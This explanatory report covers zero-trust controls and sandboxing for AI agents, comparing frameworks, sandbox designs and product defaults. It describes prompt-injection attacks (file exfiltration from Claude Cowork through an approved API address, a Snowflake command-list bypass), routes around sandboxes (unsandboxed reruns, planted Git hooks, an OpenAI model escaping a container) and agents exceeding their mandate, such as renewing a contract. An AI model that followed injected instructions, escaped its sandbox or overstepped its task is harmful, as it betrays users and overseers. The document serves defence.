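One way to apply the principle is to remove individual operations. An administrator who worries about losing the production database can remove the delete operation from the agent's tools, and Clinton writes that the agent will then never attempt it. This holds only if the agent has no other way to delete the database. Clinton notes that an agent with access to an engineer's browser or command line could delete it from there.

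Much of this is ordinary least privilege, applied to operations instead of whole systems. The newer part is limiting how far an agent can get on its own. A useful measure of this is OpenAI's "maximum completed effect", the most serious result an agent can bring about before it needs another independent decision. For the parser agent, that is a draft pull request.

### Two frameworks and one working system

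Anthropic's May 2026 framework sorts controls into three tiers. Anthropic's announcement calls them Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, but *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), a review by the access-control software vendor Pomerium, lists them as Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced. The framework also includes an eight-phase workflow that covers identity, access, sandboxing, inputs and outputs, and the agent's memory.

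The guide judges a control by whether it makes an attack impossible or merely tedious. An expired token or a missing network path stops an automated attacker, but a rate limit or an unusual port number only delays it, because it can keep trying indefinitely. The guide also makes the receiving service responsible for isolation, so each service should accept connections only from callers named in its policy. Otherwise, an attacker who gets past a network boundary can connect to every service behind it.

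According to Pomerium, even the lowest tier requires cryptographic identities, short-lived tokens and a rule that denies anything not explicitly allowed. Passwords shared between services no longer qualify. Only the top tier, which Pomerium calls aspirational for most organizations, includes re-evaluating permission at every action. A company could therefore reach the middle tier, the target for most organizations, and still decide some permissions once per session.

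OpenAI's August 2026 framework sets the strictness of a check by what the action could do, rather than by tiers. Changes to production systems, movements of sensitive data and significant payments count as consequential wherever they occur. Companies should check these actions against the agent's task and require approval where their policy calls for it. OpenAI also recommends that security teams trace the path from any text a stranger could have written to the worst effect it could cause, and identify the independent control that would stop it. A tool's permissions need another review whenever an update adds a function. Compared with Anthropic's guide, the framework gives less detail on which technologies to use and more on who is responsible for what.

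The two frameworks share most of their controls, but the difference matters most to a small company with one powerful agent. Such a company might reasonably start at the lowest of Anthropic's tiers because it is small. Under OpenAI's approach, an agent that can move money needs strict checks on its payments from the first day. OpenAI's approach seems the better guide here, since a wrong payment costs the same regardless of the security team's size.

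Either would be hard for most companies. Resilient Cyber points out that many large organizations have not yet finished applying zero trust to their employees.

*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that applies many of these ideas. A company defines an agent once, and the platform starts a separate copy for each user and task, each with a new cryptographic identity. When a copy has been idle for a set time (five minutes by default), the platform stops it and deletes its identity. Each copy can reach only the internal services listed in its rules, and those services can identify the agent making each request.

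Agyn also keeps passwords away from the model by putting them in the separate containers (isolated compartments) that run the agent's tools, never in the one that runs the agent. A prompt injection cannot make the agent reveal a database password it does not have, but it could still make the database tool run any query the tool permits.

A conversation's files remain after the copy stops so that the next copy can continue the work. Planted instructions could also remain in those files, a risk that Anthropic's engineers raise for any agent with lasting memory. Benkovich and Valkov, who work for the company that develops Agyn, report no attacks on it. Their evaluation is a table comparing the features of five platforms, and only Agyn has all the features listed.

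### Can software work out what a task needs?

Somebody has to decide which permissions each task gets. Doing this by hand for every request would often take longer than the task. In September 2026, Noyan tested whether a small language model could make these decisions (*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*).

The experiment used 600 made-up requests from six departments of an invented company. Each request had a label listing which of 15 permissions it needed, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. The riskiest permissions counted for three points, medium-risk ones for two and the rest for one, so an agent with all 15 carried 31 points of risk. Noyan trained the model on 500 requests and tested it on the other 100.

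Limiting the agent to what its department may use removed 27.9 percent of the risk points, leaving an average of 22.35 per task. Adding the model's prediction for the particular task raised the reduction to 84.4 percent, leaving an average of 4.85 points, of which only about half a point was for permissions the task did not need.

Noyan acknowledges that this measure is flawed because it counts every permission removed, including the ones the task needed, so a system that denied everything would score 100 percent. The model withheld at least one needed permission in 21 percent of the tasks, and in 23 percent when combined with department limits. Before the experiment, Noyan had set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10 percent of tasks could lack a needed permission, and precision, the share of granted permissions that were needed, had to average at least 0.90. No setting met both. Claude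 Haiku 4.5, a much larger model, withheld a needed permission in only 11 percent of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42 percent.

An agent that gets stuck on one task in five would be a serious nuisance. OpenAI warns that controls that interfere with legitimate work push people toward tools with less oversight.

All 600 requests were also legitimate, and Noyan expects the permission model to grant too much if an attacker can influence the task description. It should do well against instructions hidden in a repository, because it sets the permissions before the agent reads anything there. It would probably do badly against the pasted prompt in Anthropic's February exercise, because the request itself included reading the credentials file.

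Noyan also tried fixed rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and contacting outside web addresses. When added after the trained model, these rules did not reduce the risk any further. Without it, they cut the risk by 11.5 to 13.6 percent in three departments but blocked between 6 and 31 percent of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not use both permissions in the forbidden pair. The rules still blocked those tasks because the check ran before the work began, when the agent held both permissions but had used neither. Checking when the agent tried to use the second permission would have let those 56 through. This result is a good argument for checking actions as they happen, though Noyan has not yet tested that approach.

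### Is a sandbox just a smaller perimeter?

A sandbox is in some ways a perimeter. It has an inside and an outside with a filter between them, and the agent can generally use whatever is inside. The main difference is that an office firewall protects the machines inside from strangers, while a sandbox protects everything else from the program inside. A company can also create a new sandbox for each task and put very little in it. But a filter that checks only where a request is going has the same weakness as a firewall that does so.

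Claude Cowork launched with this problem in January 2026. The virtual machine that ran its commands could connect only to a short list of approved addresses. The list included Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use Claude, because Cowork cannot work without it.

Two days after the launch, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could use that address. In the demonstration, a user gives Cowork access to a folder of confidential real estate files, along with a document from the internet that contains hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork follows the instructions and uploads a file from the folder to that account without needing the user's approval.

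The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already revealed the weakness in October 2025, in an earlier Claude tool for running code (Underhill, 2025, *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack*). PromptArmor writes that Anthropic had acknowledged his finding but not fixed the weakness.

The filter worked as its designers intended, allowing the connection because the destination was on its list. But one of the API's functions stores files in whichever account the key belongs to. Anthropic's engineers concluded that approving an address is better understood as a "capability grant". Allowing connections to the API had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic customer's account.

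The fix was a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts requests to the API and passes on only those carrying the session token issued to that machine. The proxy rejects a request with the attacker's key because the credential is wrong, even though the destination is approved. Anthropic's servers could not have made this check because they lacked the proxy's information about which session the request should have belonged to, so the upload looked like any other customer storing a file.

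This fixed the problem for one address. A company that approves a public file-sharing site still has it there, since anyone can open an account. Clinton's July 2026 advice leaves this out. He calls a list of approved addresses the strongest control against prompt injection, arguing that a hijacked agent then cannot send data anywhere the attacker controls. But in the Cowork attack, the attacker controlled an account at an approved address.

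Clinton's article gives a harmless example of the same thing happening inside a company. Anthropic had built an agent to help with security incidents. It could read logs, post in Slack and draft documents, but it could not change code. In November 2025 the company moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause before any human arrived, then messaged another agent that could write code and had it prepare a fix. Its permission to post in Slack had therefore given it a way to request code changes. A person reviewed the fix before it went into production, and Anthropic now uses this arrangement regularly.

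Agents still need sandboxes when each action is checked, because many actions, such as reading a local file, never reach a service that could check a credential. OpenAI therefore recommends using both sandboxes and per-action checks. In its view, a rule that lets an agent analyze customer records is incomplete unless something also limits where the agent can send them.

### The right agent doing the wrong thing

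Many security specialists object that identity checks miss the main problem. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of existing standards, argues that these checks authenticate only a container, such as a token or a certificate, and establish nothing about the model inside, its instructions or the intent behind its next action. An agent can prove its identity and then act outside its mandate. Li and colleagues call the worst case a "hijacked authorized agent". Anthropic likewise concedes in its announcement that traditional access controls won't stop agents from misusing legitimate permissions.

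An agent can take an action that its permissions allow but nobody authorized, even if it hasn't been hijacked. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that is allowed to issue refunds up to a certain amount. A refund below the limit passes the access check, but the check cannot determine whether that refund needs a manager's decision or the customer's consent. OpenAI gives a similar example of an agent that processes invoices, notices that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but a renewal is a contract, and signing contracts is not part of the agent's job.

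The objection is correct about identity, and OpenAI accepts it in its guide. The usual reply is to tie the limits to the task and its effects as well as to identity. OpenAI would confine the invoice agent to invoices and require separate approval for any new commitment. Agentic Mesh's *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents*, a newsletter article that describes Anthropic's framework as incomplete on this point, proposes short-lived grants for single operations. One grant might let an agent change files only in the parser's folder and its test folder. Another might let it run the tests for the next five minutes. A separate program would check the grant and carry out the operation.

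*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) derives the limits on an agent's tool use from the user's request. These limits can only narrow the agent's existing rights. A system that misreads the request may therefore block useful work or allow something harmful, but it cannot give the agent new access.

Li and colleagues tested task-based limits against attacks using AEGIS, a system that gives each agent on a supercomputer a profile of the files, network addresses, tools and amounts of data its task requires. AEGIS compares the agent's behavior with the profile every second and can slow down, suspend or end the job. It detected all four types of attack tested, in all three trials of each. On recorded traces of the same attacks, a strict sandbox caught two of the four. AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 harmless actions, which is a small sample.

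AEGIS detects a violation only after it has begun. The median delay was half a second, and by then between 50 and 519 bytes had typically left the system, depending on the attack. Even that small amount is enough to contain a password. Detection also depends on the quality of the profile. When Li and colleagues removed any one of four specialized checks, the matching attack got through. With only rules about file locations, AEGIS caught none of these attacks. Li and colleagues recommend that people review the profiles wherever security matters most.

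Even a perfect profile can't prevent harm that an agent can do through actions its task requires. The parser agent must be able to change the parser, so it can also add a security hole. Some refund decisions pose a similar problem. A company can turn its approval thresholds into rules, but deciding whether a particular customer deserves the money takes judgment.

Some systems infer limits from a request, but *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that software can only estimate what a user intends. Nobody can look inside the user's mind afterward to check that estimate, whereas a weather forecaster can compare a forecast with the next day's weather. The paper therefore calls the term "verified intent" misleading and criticizes a standard from Mastercard and Google named "Verifiable Intent".

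The argument is a little too strong, because users can often say whether an action was what they wanted. But they usually say so after the action, and may have had no view beforehand. A developer who asks for a parser fix has probably not thought about which packages she would accept. The paper's practical suggestion is still sound. A system should report whether an action follows the rules as a yes or no, and separately show its estimate of the user's intent and how uncertain that estimate is. The developer might then learn that installing a package is within the rules and 80 percent likely to be what she meant, but she would still have to decide whether to allow it.

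## How is an agent kept away from files it does not need?

To open, change or delete a file, a program has to ask the kernel, the central part of the operating system. The kernel normally checks only whose account the program runs under, so the agent tidying a Downloads folder could also open its user's tax returns.

A sandbox changes how the computer checks an agent's access to files. Some sandboxes add stricter rules to the kernel of the user's computer (the host). Others run the agent's commands on a separate kernel, in a simulated computer that does not contain files such as the user's tax returns.

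### From process limits to virtual machines

The lightest method runs the agent's commands directly on the host and has the kernel apply extra rules to them. macOS includes a framework for this called Seatbelt. On Linux, developers combine several tools. Bubblewrap starts a program with a restricted view of the computer's files and network. Landlock confines a program to a list of folders. Seccomp filters a program's requests to the kernel and can block those that open network connections.

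Willison (2025) found in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* that the Linux version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to restrict network access. By June 2026, it used bubblewrap and seccomp by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. In both setups, a command shares the host's kernel, installed programs and any files the rules leave open.

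A container has its own set of files, and a program inside it sees one of the user's folders only if somebody mounts that folder, which makes it appear inside the container. But the program still uses the host's kernel, as Sekaran and Selajev point out in *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers*, so a flaw in that kernel could let the program escape. Pillar Security, a vendor, concludes that containers are not security boundaries at all. That is sensible advice for anyone running an attacker's code, but it is too strict for an agent that merely makes mistakes, because a mistaken cleanup command is very unlikely to exploit a kernel flaw.

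gVisor adds a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. It answers most of the container's requests itself and passes on only a limited set, so an attacker has fewer ways to reach a flaw in the real kernel.

A virtual machine has its own kernel. A hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several simulated ones, keeps this "guest" apart from the host. An agent that takes over the guest's kernel would still need to find a flaw in the hypervisor to reach the host. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts faster. When Docker's *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* announced the first preview of its sandboxes, microVMs were listed as future work. Docker's current sandboxes are microVMs.

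This order ranks the options by how hard they are to break out of, not by how much an agent can reach without breaking out. A virtual machine with the user's whole home folder mounted does not protect that folder. A process sandbox that can reach only Downloads protects tax returns stored elsewhere, unless the kernel has a flaw or the rules have a gap. Claude Code's accidental deletions all used access that the agent already had. So for ordinary accidents, which folders are shared matters more than which technology is used.

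These methods can be combined. In *Layered sandboxing for AI agents*, Geiger (2026) argues that no single sandbox technology covers every threat from a coding agent, and recommends running Red Hat's sandboxed containers together with NVIDIA's OpenShell. Geiger was writing for Red Hat, which sells the containers.

### One command in two sandboxes

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the temporary files in a project folder. The model might produce this command, which Anthropic gives as an example of something an office worker should not have to judge:

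`find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`

The command deletes every file whose name ends in `.tmp` in the current folder, which the dot stands for, and in its subfolders. If the model mistakenly writes `~` in place of the dot, the command deletes such files throughout the user's home folder.

In Claude Code on a Mac with the sandbox turned on, the harness starts the mistaken command under Seatbelt's rules. The search of the home folder succeeds because sandboxed commands can read that folder. For each match, `find` starts the deletion program `rm`, which inherits the same limits. When `rm` tries to delete a file, the kernel checks the file's location against the rules. It deletes matches in the workspace and blocks the other deletions with the error "Operation not permitted".

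The harness returns these errors to the model, which may then try to rerun the command outside the sandbox. Anthropic allows this because some legitimate tools don't work inside the sandbox. In Manual mode, the user is prompted to approve the command, and in auto mode, a second model approves or blocks it. In the mode that skips permission prompts, the command runs without approval. Users can also disable the option to rerun commands outside the sandbox.

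In Claude Cowork, the same command runs on the guest's Linux kernel, where `~` means the guest's home folder. The only user files in the guest are those in folders she has shared. The search never finds her tax returns, which she has not shared, so the kernel doesn't have to block their deletion. If the search finds a temporary file in a shared folder, the command deletes the real file on her computer, unless she shared the folder in a mode that forbids deletion.

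Both sandboxes limit the mistake to the workspace, but Claude Code's still lets the command see the names of all the files outside it and read their contents. Neither prevents the loss of a workspace `.tmp` file that turns out to matter.

### Shared folders

Folder permissions can control reading, writing and deletion separately. Cowork offers three modes: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. The last would suit a folder of family photos that an agent is supposed to sort, although the agent could still destroy a photo by overwriting it.

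OpenAI's *Permissions* defines three levels of access to a path in Codex: read, write and deny. Write access includes renaming and deleting, which have no separate setting. More specific rules override broader ones, so a user can deny access to her Documents folder but allow writing in one subfolder. She can also block access to every file whose name ends in `.env`, where developers often keep passwords and keys, while the rest of the project stays writable.

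Docker's clone mode mounts the user's code repository read-only, so the agent cannot change the original files. The agent works on a private copy inside the virtual machine, and the user decides afterward which changes to bring back. This works well for code, because programmers already have tools for comparing and merging two versions. It would be more awkward for a large collection of invoices and holiday pictures.

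All these rules depend on the sandbox correctly identifying where a file is. A symbolic link is a file that points to another location, so a link inside the shared folder may lead to a file outside it. Anthropic warns that a sandbox must follow the link before checking the destination. Otherwise, it approves a path that appears to be inside the folder and then opens a file outside it.

### The network

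Limits on file access and network access depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out sensitive files, such as the keys to a company's servers. Without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access, for example by changing a program that later runs outside it.

Sandboxes usually start with the network closed and open it one site at a time. Egress control is the term for rules about what may leave and where it may go. On Linux, Claude Code runs each sandboxed command in a network compartment with no outside connection. On a Mac, Seatbelt blocks the connections. In both cases the only route out is through a proxy that runs on the host, outside the sandbox, and checks each site's name against a list of allowed sites, which is empty at first.

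Some programs fail under this arrangement even when the site they need is on the list. Most database clients, for instance, ignore the proxy and try to connect directly, which fails.

By default, the proxy relies on the site name that the command supplies and does not decrypt the traffic, so Anthropic acknowledges that a program could disguise its real destination. Traffic that does go to an approved address can also be a problem, as the Cowork uploads showed. Broad entries in the list of allowed sites make both problems worse. Docker notes that its default list includes wildcards such as `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many services besides AI models, and tells users to remove what they don't need. OpenAI says it does not give Codex open-ended network access even when its own staff use it. Its internal policy allows expected destinations, blocks others, and requires approval for unfamiliar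 ones.

### Credentials the agent never holds

An agent that downloads private code needs a credential for the site that stores it. If the credential is in the sandbox, a hijacked agent can read it and send it to an attacker. The usual solution is to keep the credential outside the sandbox and let a proxy add it to each request.

Willison's post about Deno Sandbox, a hosted service, shows how this works. The developer gives the service a secret key and names the site it is for. Inside the sandbox, the variable that would normally hold the key contains a placeholder, which programs use as if it were the key. When a request leaves for the named site, a proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key. An attacker who steals the placeholder cannot use it outside the sandbox.

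Docker's proxy adds credentials to outgoing requests, so their values never enter the virtual machine. Anthropic says the cloud version of Claude Code keeps the user's GitHub credential on Anthropic's servers, and the virtual machine holds only a short-lived credential for that session. Claude Code on a laptop can replace credentials with placeholders, but the user has to list them because there is no built-in list of credentials to protect.

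The proxy must read encrypted traffic to make the swap, which requires an experimental setting in Claude Code. If the user doesn't turn it on, the site receives the placeholder and the login fails, but no secret is exposed. A less safe default applies when a user tells Claude Code to hide only the part of a file that matches a pattern. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code skips the rule, and commands on Linux can then read the real file. Anthropic advises blocking the whole file if the pattern might miss a secret.

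Like Agyn's separate containers, this technique prevents theft of a credential but not its misuse. Docker Sandboxes has the same limitation with the keys developers use to log in to servers. The keys stay on the host, but programs in the sandbox can have the host sign login requests with them.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic built a different kind of isolation for each of its main products.

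| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where commands run | A container on Anthropic's servers | The user's computer | A virtual machine on the user's computer |
| What isolates them | gVisor | Seatbelt or bubblewrap, if the user turns it on | The operating system vendor's hypervisor |
| User's folders within reach | None | Almost all for reading, the workspace for writing | The folders the user has shared |

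The chat service claude.ai runs code in a container whose files last only for the session. The code cannot damage the user's computer because it never runs there. Anthropic designed this sandbox mainly to protect its own systems and to protect customers from one another. However, the agent cannot work directly on a folder on the user's computer.

Claude Code works on the user's own files and launched without a sandbox. It could read files freely but asked for approval to write a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic considered this acceptable because most users were developers, who can read a command such as `rm -rf` and know what it does. Anthropic added a process sandbox later, after users had begun to approve prompts without reading them.

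Anthropic did not expect the office workers who use Cowork to evaluate commands, so it chose a boundary that holds regardless of what the user clicks. The hypervisor side enforces two of the six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's virtual machine from outside the guest's kernel, so those two would still work if an agent gained full control of the guest.

Anthropic concludes that isolation should match the user's capacity for oversight. This has some merit, but a person's ability to read a command has little to do with how much they could lose. The rule gives the weaker boundary to developers, whose laptops often hold the more valuable secrets. In Anthropic's February exercise, for example, Claude Code, a tool for developers, sent out an employee's cloud credentials.

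### The whole agent or only its commands

A sandbox can surround the entire agent, including its harness, or only the commands that the harness runs. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. It does not cover the agent's own tools for reading and editing files, its connection to websites, or any MCP servers on the computer. Claude Code's file-reading tool follows separate permission rules, so blocking sandboxed commands from reading a folder does not block that tool. The agent in the code editor Zed has a similar gap because its sandbox covers only terminal commands and a tool for fetching web pages.

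Anthropic considers the command sandbox insufficient for agents that run unattended. It recommends running their whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's own sandbox runtime, a separate program that applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to all of it. Docker Sandboxes also sandboxes the whole agent.

When the whole agent runs inside the sandbox, nobody has to work out which tools the sandbox covers. But the harness often holds the credentials for its own account, which are then inside the sandbox too. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access in a development container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

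In November 2026 Simon Willison released prototypes of a third arrangement. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes leaving the agent on the user's computer and sending every command to a separate sandbox. The agent may be Claude Code, Codex or an open-source agent called Pi. In the simplest setup, the user starts a sandbox from the project folder with one command, then starts Pi with another that switches off its built-in tools. Pi can then read and write files only through the sandbox, which contains only the project folder. The network is closed unless the user opens it, and a proxy can add credentials to requests.

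Willison built three versions of the sandbox. The first runs a simulated PC inside WebAssembly, a format for running programs in a restricted environment, so it needs no special software, only the common tool Node.js. The second uses Apple's container system, and the third uses a virtual machine. All three accept the same instructions, so each agent works with every sandbox.

He considered putting the agent inside the sandbox but kept it outside, because there it cannot alter its own program or immediate surroundings, and the boundary is easier to define and check. He also wanted protection that does not depend on any model's judgment, especially for people who use small, cheap models, which make more mistakes and are more vulnerable to prompt injection.

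This design requires switching off the harness's built-in tools, because even one tool that can open files directly would let the agent bypass the sandbox. The harness still runs as trusted software with the user's full rights, so an external sandbox protects against a confused or hijacked model but not against a malicious update to Claude Code or Pi.

Anthropic's Cowork at first ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine. No program outside it could grant exceptions, whereas in Claude Code a clever prompt injection or a careless click can let a command run outside the sandbox. But when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside and left code execution inside, so Claude can still answer the user and help fix the problem. Anthropic judges the effect on security to be minimal because the virtual machine still limits all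 the code that the agent runs.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers outside, partly because some need to work with other programs on the host. That change seems more significant. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software the user has installed, so a malicious one runs with the user's ambient authority. Docker likewise runs local MCP servers on the host and tells users to treat them as trusted.

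### What the main coding agents allow by default

Most people never change a security setting, so their protection depends on the defaults. Codex turns its sandbox on automatically, while Claude Code leaves its sandbox off until the user turns it on. A new Claude Code session in the terminal starts in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Claude Code's Manual mode prompts the user before its file tools leave the starting folder, but Anthropic notes that a command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can.

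Once a sandbox is on, the defaults look much alike.

| Product | Sandboxed commands can read | They can write to | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The whole computer, except a few denied folders | The workspace and a temporary folder | Closed until the user, or in auto mode a second model, approves a site |
| Codex | Files almost anywhere | The workspace and temporary folders | Off |
| Cursor | The file system, except files the user has told Cursor to ignore | The workspace and temporary folders | Blocked |
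| Docker Sandboxes | The shared folder | The shared folder | Blocked except for listed sites |

The Docker row describes a whole agent running in a microVM. It assumes the standard setup in Docker's *Default security posture*, where the shared folder is the one the user starts from. The agent also has a private disk inside the microVM.

By default, the three coding agents' own sandboxes stop an agent from changing files it does not need, but not from reading them. If a user runs Codex in her Downloads folder, the sandbox protects her tax returns from accidental deletion, but a command could still print them. OpenAI describes this as a balance between effectiveness and safety. A build may need compilers, libraries and settings from all over the disk, so a sandbox that hid them would break ordinary work.

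The drawback is that credentials are usually readable too, as Pillar Security points out. Closing the network stops a command from sending them directly to an attacker, but whatever the agent reads still goes to the company that runs the model. Users can tighten these defaults. Claude Code has a setting that hides the home folder, except for the workspace, from sandboxed commands, and Codex can limit reading to the files that common tools need.

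Cursor and Claude Code also differ in when commands can run outside the sandbox. Cursor lets commands on a user's approved list skip it. Other commands need approval to leave it, according to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, which introduced the feature. Claude Code's sandbox needs a Linux layer to work on Windows. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, it should refuse to run them, and Anthropic offers a setting for that.

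### Tests of several sandboxes

Few comparisons between products exist so far. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, Kudelski Security, November 2026) compares nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell. These products take varied approaches. For example, nono applies process limits, while Docker Sandboxes starts a virtual machine.

TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reports a small test from September 2026 that included nono, Claude Code's built-in sandbox and two of TNG's own tools. The testers built a fake app with keys in a `.env` file, put fake secrets outside the project, and gave the agent a list of attacks to try. They switched off the approval prompts so that only the sandbox could stop the agent.

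None of the four sandboxes blocked everything. Claude Code's sandbox did well at preventing writes outside the project, but the agent read the `.env` file and sent all of it to an outside site. nono could not block individual files inside an allowed folder on Linux, and its network limits needed careful configuration. TNG's process-based tool blocked access to the keys and to files outside the project. In TNG's container, the agent had full control and deleted the container's whole file system, but the host was unharmed.

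TNG's own tools did well in its test, which is a reason for some caution. According to Anthropic's documentation, switching off Claude Code's approval prompts makes its sandbox allow sites that are not on the list, unless the user has also set a strict list. The open network that TNG found therefore probably resulted from the test's setup. Like TNG, plenty of users switch off the prompts so that the agent can work without interruption, and they may not realize that this also opens the network.

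The `.env` file was in the workspace, where an agent can read everything unless someone has made an exception, so the result does not depend on that setting.

### What isolation cannot do

A sandbox does not distinguish important files in the workspace from unimportant ones, so an agent with write access to a folder of contracts can corrupt every one of them without violating the sandbox's rules.

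A sandbox also keeps no record that can be used to undo a permitted action. Deleting a Docker sandbox removes everything inside the virtual machine, but the agent's changes to a shared folder stay on the host. OpenAI recommends that developers frequently save versions of their code with Git, the standard tool for tracking changes, so they can return to an earlier one. Office workers need backups for the same purpose, but neither Git nor a backup can take back an email the agent was allowed to send.

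A hijacked agent could also get around the sandbox by adding a harmful line to a project file that later runs outside it. Development projects contain many files that run automatically, such as build instructions, editor tasks and Git hooks (scripts that Git runs at certain moments). When the user later builds the project in her own terminal, the harmful line runs with all her rights. Docker advises reviewing changes before running anything, and notes that the user has to check Git hooks separately because they do not appear in the usual list of changes.

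Codex keeps Git's internal folder and its own settings read-only. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to Git hooks, editor settings and the scripts that run when a terminal opens. It also protects Claude Code's own configuration files, which a command could otherwise change to give itself more access in the next session. These protections can have gaps. On Linux, Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime lists the files to protect when it starts, so it does not protect those in a repository that the agent downloads during the session.

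A file access list cannot protect the source code, because the agent's job is to change it. Anyone who runs the finished program outside the sandbox is trusting the agent's work. It is safer to run both the tests and the program inside the sandbox until somebody has reviewed the code.

Isolated agents can also affect one another through anything they share. Docker gives supported agents a common store of skills. An agent whose sandbox has permission to write to that store can change instructions that an agent in another sandbox later follows. Willison quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on a real case in which agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for each other in a shared store of software packages, and those instructions changed what the recipients did.

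### What has failed in practice

Anthropic found the well-established parts of its sandboxes (gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors) dependable, but the parts it built itself failed, including the proxy that let Cowork's files out through an approved address. Its engineers explain that the older components had survived years of attacks by capable adversaries before AI agents existed.

A second group of failures came from reading a project's settings too early. When a user opens an unfamiliar folder, Claude Code shows a dialog asking whether she trusts its contents. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three vulnerabilities in which code from the folder could run before she answered. In the most direct case, Claude Code loaded the project's settings during startup, and those settings could include a command to run. The sandbox gave no protection because the code could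 run before any sandboxed command had started. Anthropic fixed all three vulnerabilities by not reading such settings until the user has agreed.

A related weakness lasted longer, until version 2.1.285 of Claude Code. A user could forbid the agent to rerun blocked commands outside the sandbox, but a project's own settings could override that choice. In both cases, an untrusted folder could help set the limits on what its own contents could do.

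Lists of "safe" commands have also failed by letting other programs run without approval. Snowflake, a data company, had an agent that ran certain commands without approval, including `cat`, which normally just displays a file. PromptArmor showed that a line beginning with `cat` could start other programs too, and that instructions hidden in a code repository could make the agent write such a line. Snowflake has fixed the flaw. Willison, who reported on the case, distrusts all such lists and prefers to assume that a command might do anything its process is allowed to do. A sandbox works on that assumption, because the kernel applies the sandbox's rules to whatever a command attempts, however harmless its text looks.

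Anthropic's good record with mature components covers only its own products. In the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, an OpenAI model with its safeguards switched off broke out of a sandboxed container during a test of its hacking ability. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek thought that an openly available model from 2025 could have done the same with suitable tools, and that people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure.

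In Anthropic's own three incidents, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a partner company had left the network open, so Claude did not have to break out to reach real systems. The test instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, and it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

A user can check in a minute whether a sandbox is restricting where an agent's commands can write files. For Claude Code, Anthropic suggests asking the agent to create an empty file in the home folder, outside the workspace. If the file appears, the sandbox is not restricting the agent's commands properly.

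## What does isolation cost developers?

Turning on a sandbox usually reduces interruptions, because commands can run inside it without approval. When Anthropic added a process sandbox to Claude Code, it recorded an 84 percent drop in approval prompts. Cursor also built its sandbox to reduce interruptions, as an alternative to very detailed lists of permitted commands.

Developers pay in other ways, mostly in setup time and in tools that stop working.

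### Setup and upkeep

On a Mac, typing `/sandbox` in Claude Code opens a panel where users can turn on the sandbox. On Linux, users first need to install two packages, and on recent versions of Ubuntu they may also need to change a security policy that stops one of the packages from working.

A virtual machine takes more work because it starts without the developer's tools, settings and logins. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents. Twenty-six used some kind of sandbox, seven had stopped using one, and 35 had never tried. Of the 33 who had used one, eight complained about setting everything up from scratch, eight about getting network connections to work, and seven about sharing files with the host. Only four found the sandbox slow. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

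Inconvenience doesn't seem to be the main reason people don't use sandboxes. Of the 35 respondents who had never used one, 21 had never considered it, and only four had looked into it and found it too difficult. Prasakis recruited through professional and university contacts, and a third of the respondents worked in security, so sandbox use is probably less common among developers in general.

Prasakis also tested five virtual-machine sandboxes for the Mac on 23 practical capabilities, such as keeping installed packages after a restart. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. Prasakis built SideKernel, so its tie for first place deserves some skepticism. But Docker's lead over the other three suggests that better products could remove much of the setup work.

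Developers have to maintain a sandbox after they set it up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

### Tools that stop working

Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting*, a guide from an open-source project that runs Claude Code in a sandbox, lists these failures. Many of them look like unrelated bugs.

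Many developers sign their code changes with a cryptographic key to prove who made them. A background program often holds the key, and Git reaches it through a socket, a channel between programs on the same computer. If the sandbox blocks the socket, Git may report that the key is missing, and a developer could easily spend an hour troubleshooting the key before suspecting the sandbox. On Linux, the only setting that restores the connection also opens every other socket the sandbox can see.

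Tests often fail too. A typical test starts a small server on the laptop and connects to it. Newer versions of Claude Code's sandbox block programs from accepting connections unless the user changes a setting. Even then, the network proxy may block the test from reaching its own server, and fixing that requires another change.

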